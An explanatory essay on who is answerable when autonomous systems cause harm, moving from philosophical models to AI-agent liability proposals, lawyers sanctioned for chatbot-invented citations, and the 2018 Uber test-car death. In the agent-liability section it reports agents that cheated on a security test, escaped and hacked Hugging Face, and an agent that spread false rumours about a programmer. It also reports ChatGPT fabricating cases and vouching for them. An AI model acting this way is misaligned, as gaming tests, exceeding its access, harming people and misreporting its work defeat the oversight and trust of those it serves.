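Matthias argued that nobody can justly answer for a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. Köhler replies that this conflates two kinds of unpredictability. No human can foresee the moves of the best chess programs, but these programs cannot hurt anyone. Sending an armed robot into battle without being able to predict what it will do would be reckless, so its unpredictability is a reason to blame whoever sent it. By contrast, the makers of a well-tested car know roughly what it will do but cannot rule out a rare failure. A user who knows of this risk may be responsible if the car fails, depending on how likely the failure was and how bad the harm is. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls the result an accident and denies that it leaves a responsibility gap.

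By the usual definition it does leave one, as the blameless version of the shuttle crash did. Köhler's best defence is the comparison with animals. When a dog bites a stranger after years of good behaviour, there may be nobody to blame, although a man who bit a stranger would be blamed. Few people think morality has failed in the dog's case. But we don't rely on dogs for work like driving taxis. If software takes over most of the driving, blameless accidents, now rare, could become the normal kind of crash.

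Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, offers a stricter view, based on delegation. Porter imagines Jacinta riding in a self-driving car. Flickering light from shadows across the street delays the car's sensors, so it detects a child in the road late and prompts Jacinta to take over when she no longer has time to do so. The child is injured. Porter attributes the injury both to Jacinta, who delegated the driving, and to the people who designed and approved the car for that purpose, although none of them foresaw it.

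Attributing the harm to these people opens them to moral judgement but does not in itself blame them. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, or if their purpose in delegating did not justify the risk. Köhler might conclude that the harm was an accident and stop there, but Porter would ask whether a more restful trip to the supermarket was worth the danger to children on the way. That question seems fair to ask a carmaker but harder to ask Jacinta.

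### A case that separates the two models

In most cases Nyholm and Köhler blame the same people. Their models can differ only when someone supervises a machine without using it, or uses a machine that nobody supervises.

Suppose a salvage firm sends a robot into a harbour to cut up a wreck, and the port posts an inspector on the quay with a stop button. She has no interest in the wreck and did not choose the robot. The robot injures a diver while she is looking at her phone. Under the supervisor model, she is answerable because she was supervising the robot and could have stopped it, but under the instrument model she is not, because she was not using the robot for anything. Köhler could still blame her for neglecting her post, as we would blame a lifeguard who looked away, but not for misusing an instrument.

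In a version of the case without the inspector or the button, the robot works alone on the seabed until its battery dies, and nobody can stop it, update it or call it back. Köhler's rules still apply to the firm, which chose to use a cutting machine where people dive. Nyholm limits his model to machines that people can control at least indirectly, so this case falls outside it and might be a real gap. He could answer that the firm is responsible because it started the job. But starting a machine for your own purposes and leaving it to work is a way of using it, so he would be borrowing Köhler's explanation.

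The instrument model therefore works better when a machine causes harm faster than anyone can react, because most of the duties under that model come before the machine starts. The supervisor model works better for people whose only job is to watch the machine.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Lawyers also draw the comparison with animals, because the law has long made people pay for what their animals do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a law on AI agents based on the Animals Act 1971, a British statute. The law would identify an agent's keeper and, if the agent was of a dangerous kind, hold her strictly liable, whatever her state of mind. A user who knew of the danger and lost control of the agent would answer for the harm that followed. The paper concedes that if an agent misbehaves rarely and at random, its user may have no way of knowing it is dangerous. Strict liability can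 make someone pay for harm that Köhler would call an accident.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society sort AI agents by how dangerous and how domesticated they are. They borrow the idea from medieval England. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the law there controlled dangerous dogs through their owners, while people tolerated foxes and set out to eliminate wolves, neither of which had a keeper.

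A harmless agent with a clear owner is a Pomeranian. Farrar's example is a New York City chatbot that told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city remains responsible for the chatbot. A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull, because it is dangerous but a hospital answers for it. An open-source language model that thousands of developers have copied and changed is a fox. A wolf is both dangerous and beyond anyone's control. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock adds the stray, an agent that someone started on a task long ago and forgot.

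Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues turn this scheme into a legal proposal in *Charter of the AI Forest*, a paper named after the English Charter of the Forest of 1217. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), a domesticated agent would carry a "digital collar", identification that shows what it can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a kind of corporation. It would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network, and Boddy and his colleagues predict that some wild agents would choose this to get access.

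The collar addresses a practical problem. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that before anyone can be accountable for harm by an AI, the law has to establish which AI did it, and this is hard when AIs can be copied, split and merged. But a collar only helps the victim find out whom to ask, and does not give that person any more control over the agent.

The Harvard scheme blurs this distinction because its scale of domestication combines whether an agent has an owner with whether anyone can control it. Farrar illustrates the wolf with an incident in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. The agents had escaped control, but their owner was known, so they were more like runaway pit bulls than wolves. Weinstock's example of a fox is an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer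 who had rejected its code. Yao describes what appears to be the same incident, and says the agent had an operator who gave it wide freedom and did not read the post before it went out. On either Nyholm's model or Köhler's, that operator should have to explain what the agent did.

Some agents do lose their owners. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) compares agents whose owners have died with feral animals, and discusses attaching a named human to each agent so that someone remains accountable. Attaching a named human fits both philosophical models better than incorporation does. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose objection appears in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), asks what we could do to an agent with no money to lose and no body to lock up. Compulsory insurance deals with the lack of money, but not with a second objection, from an article excerpted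 in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). According to the article, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have for two thousand years acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An insured agent with no officeholders could compensate a victim, but there would be no person to explain what happened.

Other legal scholars hold humans responsible without calling the machine a tool. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe AI systems as agents that are not persons, and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals, much as Köhler does in moral terms. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", but insist that liability must end with a human or an existing kind of legal person, such as a company (paper summarised in Legal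 Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026).

### Responsibility spread over a network

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, argue that it is a mistake to look for a particular person or organisation to hold responsible, as all these writers do. They hold that people, organisations and devices produce actions jointly, which they call co-agency, and that this requires no shared intention. A robot depends on the people who install and maintain it, and their work in turn depends on the robot. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from these relations and that we cannot assign it to separate actors.

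They illustrate this with Noah, a boy in a case they put together from current clinical observations. He learns to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic, and within two years the habit has become a compulsion. Three years after that, he gets therapy, and a research study offers him a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate and alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists hope it will help him between weekly 45-minute sessions, although they know little about how it processes the data. His father worries that Noah will come to depend on a device that nobody has fully validated. Because Noah's washing is partly automatic, Kropp and Renner refuse to contrast humans who choose with machines that only follow rules.

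Their account explains why a therapist would use the wristband at all, which the dog handler's duties leave out. They expect that if the wristband works, it will spread quickly because therapy places are scarce, and that billing rules and families' expectations will then adapt to it. Ten years from now, a therapist may have little real choice about handing one out, and checking that she used it carefully would not explain why she used it.

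But suppose the wristband misreads Noah's stress, and the false alerts make him wash more. His mother will want an explanation, which a network cannot give. Kropp and Renner define accountability as attaching to an agent who must answer for actions and omissions. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that we cannot assign responsibility to separate actors. The claim is more convincing if they mean that no one person bears all the responsibility. The therapist can explain why she offered the wristband, the researchers can explain how far they had tested it, and the manufacturer can explain how it detects stress.

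Kropp and Renner also observe that when nobody coordinates such a network, its members know too little about one another and responsibility becomes fragmented. This is a good reason to make someone responsible for the coordination. In Noah's case, that could be the head of the study, who should be the first to answer his mother, even if that means questioning the therapists and the manufacturer beforehand.

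## Lawyers who file citations invented by AI

A lawyer who uses a chatbot to help write a court filing is in a far better position to supervise it than the driver in Florida or the radiologist was to supervise their machines. She chooses the tool, usually has hours or days to check what it produces, and knows how to look up a case. She is in the loop, because nothing reaches the court until she or a colleague signs and files it. The supervisor model fits her better than it fits anyone else in the cases that follow.

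Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and chatbots sometimes produce citations to decisions that don't exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six invented decisions. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, the lawyers at first stood by the decisions and gave the court copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

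One of the lawyers later filed screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. *ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024)*, by the legal technology company Vaquill, recounts that the judge did not accept this as an excuse. Asking a human assistant the same question would have been a sensible first step, since an assistant who lied could lose her job, but the lawyer was only checking again with the source of the error.

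### The rules on supervising assistants

Each US state sets its own rules of conduct for lawyers, mostly based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body. Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers, and any lawyer who directly supervises another, to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the supervision of people who are not lawyers, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Under both rules, a supervisor is responsible for a junior's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Otherwise she is responsible only for her own efforts to prevent it.

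The ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff comply and are trained. As Vaquill points out, the comparison of AI itself to an assistant comes from the states, not the ABA committee. Florida's bar advised lawyers that many of the standards for nonlawyer assistants are a useful guide to using AI, and a Texas ethics committee likened the risks to those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants".

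The ABA committee set no fixed amount of checking, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a contract-summarising tool on a small set of documents and found it accurate may not need to check every later summary by hand. A partner comes to trust a junior in much the same way. But this reasoning doesn't apply to citations, which are quick to look up and do serious damage if they are false. The committee cited a Stanford study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer would need evidence of that before relying on one.

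States have since begun to write AI into their rules for lawyers. In *In Re Amendments to the Arkansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2025), the Arkansas Supreme Court proposed that "non-human assistance" should not excuse or mitigate a violation, and proposed changing "assistants" to "assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3. In June 2026, Rhode Island's highest court adopted advisory guidelines that make partners, managers and supervisory lawyers responsible for a firm's use of AI. A committee of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) reproduced the guidelines in its meeting papers. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead treats AI as a tool that lawyers' assistants use, and would have lawyers instruct their assistants in how to use it.

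California has also passed a statute, SB 574, which takes effect in January 2027. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) presents it as a ban on fully handing core legal work over to AI. According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, the bill had required "the attorney" responsible for a filing to have personally read and verified every citation, and a late amendment changed "the attorney" to "an attorney". The change seems to let one member of a team do the checking for the others.

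### Three lawyers and five false citations

This division of work went badly wrong in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prisons. In May 2025 Dunn's lawyers, from the large firm Butler Snow, filed two motions, one to question Johnson under oath and one to make him answer written questions and hand over documents. The motions contained five false citations, one of which gave a database number that led to a maritime injury case. Johnson's side alerted the court, which searched for the citations and could not find them.

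Three lawyers were responsible for the motions:

| Lawyer | Position | Part in the motions | What he checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Reeves | Partner and assistant head of the practice group | Asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to the drafts | None of the five citations |
| William Cranford | Worked under the other two | Drafted, signed and filed both motions | Grammar and typing errors in Reeves's additions |
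| William Lunsford | Partner and head of the group | Let Cranford add his name to both motions | Nothing in one motion, and mainly the facts and headings in the other |

Lunsford had not used ChatGPT for the motions and did not know that Reeves had. The firm's policy required Reeves to get written permission from the head of his group, and Lunsford had never received such a request. He told the court that in his group, whoever adds a citation makes sure it is right, so he would not have expected Cranford to check a senior colleague's work. Cranford described the same practice.

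They had enough time. Reeves returned his changes to the second motion in the early hours of a Sunday, and Cranford sent round a new draft that evening. Lunsford approved it within about fifteen minutes. Cranford filed it at 4:21 on Monday afternoon.

Judge Anna Manasco had trouble finding a rule that applied. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who presents a filing certifies that she has reasonably inquired into the law behind it, but the rule does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence. Alabama's rule against false statements to a court covers only statements the lawyer knows are false. The judge therefore used the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent.

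She found that all three men met this standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings, and Cranford could have exposed the problem with a spot check. Lunsford led the group and was the only one of the three the state had appointed as a deputy attorney general, but he had not verified anything or asked anyone else to. Three hours after she ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, he asked to be excused from the hearing without having looked into the accusation, and she held that against him too.

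The judge publicly reprimanded the three, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. She considered a fine too weak. The firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal arguments, but she called this "pure luck" and gave no credit for it. She did not sanction the firm itself, which had warned its lawyers about AI since June 2023, or two colleagues whose names were on the motions but who had played no part in them.

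Giving all three men the same punishment is harder to justify. Outside lawyers hired by the firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. Lunsford's trust in his colleagues had therefore been well placed until then, though he had never checked whether it was. Reeves knew where the citations came from and broke a policy he knew about, so he deserves more blame. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), an article from EDRM, an organisation that works on electronic evidence, questions the severity of the decision and argues for sanctions that fit the case. But the judge mainly wanted to deter other lawyers, and for that purpose what each man deserved mattered less.

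### Failing to supervise, or signing unread

The judge punished Cranford because he signed and filed the motions without checking them. She would have had the same reason if Reeves had made up the cases himself, and she wrote that fake citations are an extreme failure of duty "whether generated by artificial or human intelligence". Under the supervisor model, the lawyers' fault would be failing to oversee something like an assistant. This doesn't describe Cranford, who worked for Reeves and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

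Her order quotes a 1989 Supreme Court decision that calls the signer's responsibility "personal, nondelegable". It also cites *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned lawyers who had never seen the motions filed with their signatures. The Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly* similarly describes checking citations under SB 574 as nondelegable. For invented citations, then, the signature explains more than the analogy with an assistant, because lawyers vouch for what they sign, wherever it came from. Köhler's instrument model accounts for Reeves, who used a tool carelessly, but not for Cranford, who used none.

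But the two colleagues the judge released also had their names on the motions, so the signature does not explain why she treated Lunsford differently. Lunsford had allowed the use of his name, and he ran a team in which nobody had to check a senior lawyer's citations. These were failures in managing people rather than software.

Supervision also matters for work that no one files in court. Suppose a lawyer has an AI system summarise 5,000 leases for a client who wants to buy a shopping centre, and the system misses a clause that lets the largest tenant leave. Even if the lawyer signed nothing, we would judge her by how well she supervised the system. We would ask whether she tested it, how many summaries she compared with the leases, and whether she told the client how she did the work.

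The analogy with a junior lawyer is weakest on trust. A partner can rely on a junior partly because the junior could lose her licence and must answer for her own conduct under Rule 5.2, which Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* lists as relevant to AI. Software has no licence to lose, so a lawyer has less reason to take its work on trust, even if it makes no more mistakes than a junior would.

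### Whether the threat of sanctions works

After the *Mata* case, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, looked back on this hope as naive. Charlotin's database has grown quickly since then:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
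| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The December figure comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The October figure, which includes 1,492 cases in the United States, comes from Vaquill. The database grew by just under three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day in each of the next two periods, so the rate of new cases has levelled off.

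These figures are a poor measure of deterrence. Charlotin mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and courts may decide months after the filing. He also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. Far more lawyers may now be using AI, so the error rate per filing could be falling while the total rises. Better detection might explain some of the growth, but eDiscovery Today doubts this because it would expect better detection to have also found many more cases from 2023 and 2024.

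Judge Manasco took the number of cases as proof that fines and embarrassment do not deter lawyers. Some penalties have since become much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. Butler Snow's remedy may do more good than a larger fine. The firm promised that someone would confirm every citation before a document goes to court, so that no one has to assume a colleague has done it.

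### What makes it fair to hold the lawyer answerable

It can be fair to blame a lawyer for an invented citation even if blaming her deters nobody. What matters is whether she had a reasonable chance to prevent the error. Five features of her position give her that chance and make it fair to expect her to use it:

1. **Time.** She can check the draft before it does any harm. Even a busy lawyer can usually find a few minutes for each citation.
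2. **Access to the facts.** She can compare the citation with the published decision, without knowing how the chatbot produced it. The radiologist had no such record to consult when he had to decide whether to trust the system.
3. **Skill.** Her training taught her to find a case and to tell whether it supports an argument.
4. **Authority to refuse.** She can delete a citation or decline to sign. A junior has less freedom in practice, but Cranford could have looked up Reeves's cases without asking anyone's permission.
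5. **A role freely taken on.** She chose a profession in which she vouches for what she files, and clients pay her for it.

People who represent themselves in court may lack several of these. They may not know how to find a case or be able to pay for a legal database, and they may be representing themselves only because they cannot afford a lawyer. In 2023 an Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man who had cited nonexistent authorities, possibly with help from a chatbot, but it did not penalise him.

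A lawyer can also lack one of the features. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware ruling of November 2026 on a brief with false citations. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was the local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. He was as answerable for the brief as the other two but had much less time to find its errors.

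## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018

The driver of a self-driving test car has to notice trouble while the car is moving and then has a few seconds to act, whereas a lawyer who doubts a citation can stop and look it up. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and watch the road, but she was looking down. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

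### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was traveling at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit, when Herzberg started crossing the road from the median, where there was no crosswalk.

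The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. With the brakes fully on, the car could have stopped in about 70 feet. But the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
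| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It then could not detect that she was crossing the road, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane like traffic. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's drivers routinely encountered such people, and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them.

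At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented the crash, but the car did not brake.

### What the car was designed not to do

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second whenever it detected an emergency that called for hard braking. During that second the software could check whether the danger was real, or the driver could take over, but no alarm sounded to alert her when the second began.

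If the car could still avoid a collision after the pause, it would brake, using at most about three-quarters of what its brakes could achieve on that road. If it could not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. The engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The Volvo came with factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British firm, Thatcham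 Research, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

Nothing on the car had broken. Its sensors reported no faults, and the braking software worked as designed. Uber's design relied on the driver for the emergency braking that the software would not do. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many accidents happen this way, with every part of a system working as intended.

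### Where the driver was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

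Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been using a tablet Uber had installed for reporting problems, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. A streaming service's records showed her account playing a television show for the whole trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. Her guilty plea did not settle which account was true. If the lawyers were right, Uber may have had a larger part in distracting her, but she was not watching the road in either account.

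In video from the car's forward camera, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before the impact. The road was better lit than it looks in the video. Four days after the crash, a police officer in dark clothes stood near the same spot with a bicycle, and a second officer at the wheel of the Uber car could see the first from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

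That estimate may be cautious. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet from the point where it hit her. Since it needed only about 70 feet to stop, an attentive driver could have waited more than two seconds after the bend before braking.

### What investigators and prosecutors decided

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to address automation complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which may have been influenced by drugs.

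Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in that work. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

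Uber banned phones at the wheel, and its rules called for dismissing drivers who used them. But of the 18 drivers it caught between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. Managers seldom looked at the recordings from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem, so they probably missed others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

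When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisor. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, thought the crash was predictable except for its time and place. He accused Uber itself of automation complacency because it had removed the second person when the tests were going well.

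The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. She suspected that the video did not show the collision accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the driver should have been able to see. The NTSB did not publish its findings about Uber's management until eight months later. By then, as Fortune (2019) reported, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

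Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer told the court that, with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

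### Why people stop watching a reliable machine

People are bad at supervising automated machines. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they think a machine will run it better than a person. They then leave the person to do whatever they could not automate and to check that the machine is working. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. Operators who seldom take control also get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual.

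The NTSB reviewed studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and concluded that people are less likely to notice a failure when a system rarely fails. Making the software more reliable can therefore make its supervisor worse at noticing when it fails.

Drivers are also slow to take over from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when asked to do so with no emergency. People react faster when they can see danger, but even the quickest driver in the study took about ten times as long as the alarm in Tempe allowed.

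None of this fully explains what Vasquez did. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention had not had time to fade on that trip. The 73 earlier laps are a better explanation, because they may have taught her that nothing happened when she looked away, which would have made her more likely to stream a show.

In *Death By Uber 4*, an article on his website Visual Expert, Marc Green objects that the NTSB described an inevitable loss of vigilance but still named the driver as the probable cause. He also dislikes the term "automation complacency" because it implies that the fault lies in the driver's mind. Elsewhere on the site, he criticises the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people perform much worse when supervising a self-driving car than when driving an ordinary one.

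Green is right that a lapse most people would have is a poor reason to single out one driver. Since the lapse is so common, there is good reason to ask why her employer had not planned for it. But research on vigilance shows that attention drifts, not that a driver cannot help streaming television. The NTSB also did not contradict itself, since a failure can be predictable and still cause a crash.

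### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and they did not recover from the stall. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish emphasizes that automation contributed to those errors,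 because it had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in difficult conditions.

Vasquez resembles these pilots in one respect. Several groups of people contributed to Herzberg's death, and prosecutors charged only the person nearest to the machine. But the pilots were trying to save their plane with the little information they had. Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies, because she could have stopped the car by pressing a pedal and all the information she needed was visible through the windscreen.

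Controlling a car arguably includes being able to keep your attention on it, and Uber's way of testing made this harder. Vasquez worked alone, on a route she knew well, and could expect that nobody would check the recordings. These conditions are a strong reason to blame Uber, but they excuse her only in part, because she could still have left the phone in her bag.

### Whom people blame

Elish studied how the public and official investigators explain accidents. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment to find out how ordinary people assign responsibility, reported in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each person read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose partly automated car has driven itself without trouble for a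 long time. The car then meets a situation it cannot handle and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

Robyn pays full attention in one story and is distracted in the other four, for a shorter or longer time. In two of those four, Robyn chooses the distraction, by looking for a podcast or reading the news. In the other two, Robyn daydreams about dinner or a holiday. Participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able to take control. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash.

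Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver, Robyn. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points lower than Robyn's, and the car's was about 65 points lower. Participants held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one, but whether Robyn had chosen the distraction made no significant difference. They recognised that a distracted Robyn was less able to take control, but this reduced ability had no measurable effect on how responsible they held Robyn, and it did not lead them to shift responsibility to the manufacturer.

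Beckers and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which found that when a driver and an automated car make the same mistake, people blame the driver more. When the car has no steering wheel, pedals or override button, people shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer. Giving a driver a control that she has no time to use may therefore be enough to keep the blame on her.

The 2022 experiment has weaknesses. Its title describes crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but participants had to infer from the stories that Robyn had no chance of avoiding the crash. As published, the longer daydream lasts only "a few seconds", which may help explain why the length of the distraction made no clear difference. Half the participants were 25 or younger, and most had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

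The question was also ambiguous, because the researchers wanted "responsible" to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who gave Robyn 90 points may have meant that Robyn deserved blame, or only that Robyn was the driver and had to answer for the crash. The second judgement can be fair even if Robyn could not have prevented the crash. Many participants pointed out that Robyn had chosen to use the car and should have known that it needed supervision. That is a good reason to make Robyn answerable, but a weak reason to blame a driver who was watching the road and had too little time to react.

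### A broken duty and a death

Vasquez had a clearer duty than Robyn, because watching the car was her job. Uber had trained her for three weeks and told her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She could see the road, she knew how to drive, and she could stop the car without asking anyone. Much the same features make it fair to hold a lawyer answerable for a false citation. But a lawyer can choose when to check her work, while a safety driver has to be alert all the time because she does not know when she will need to step in.

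So Vasquez deserves blame for failing to watch the road, but it is less clear how much more she deserves because Herzberg died. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without hitting anyone, a worse lapse than the five-second one during which Herzberg was crossing. The nine drivers Uber caught with phones and retrained had broken the same rule. If blame depends only on what people choose and know, Vasquez may deserve little more of it than they do. This is the problem of moral luck, and philosophers disagree about whether a bad outcome can make someone more blameworthy.

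Her conviction happens to reflect this distinction. In Arizona, negligent homicide requires causing a death, but a person can commit endangerment by recklessly putting someone at serious risk, even if nobody is hurt. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, so she was convicted for the risk she took and not for the death. Because this was a plea bargain, we can infer little from it about what a jury would have decided.

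Vasquez is answerable for the death, even if it does not add to her blame, because she would probably have prevented it by watching the road. Uber's engineers and managers are answerable too, and neither their fault nor hers cancels the other. The engineers disabled a braking system that would probably have saved Herzberg, and did not fully replace it. The managers removed the second person from the car, who might have seen Herzberg or reminded Vasquez to look up.

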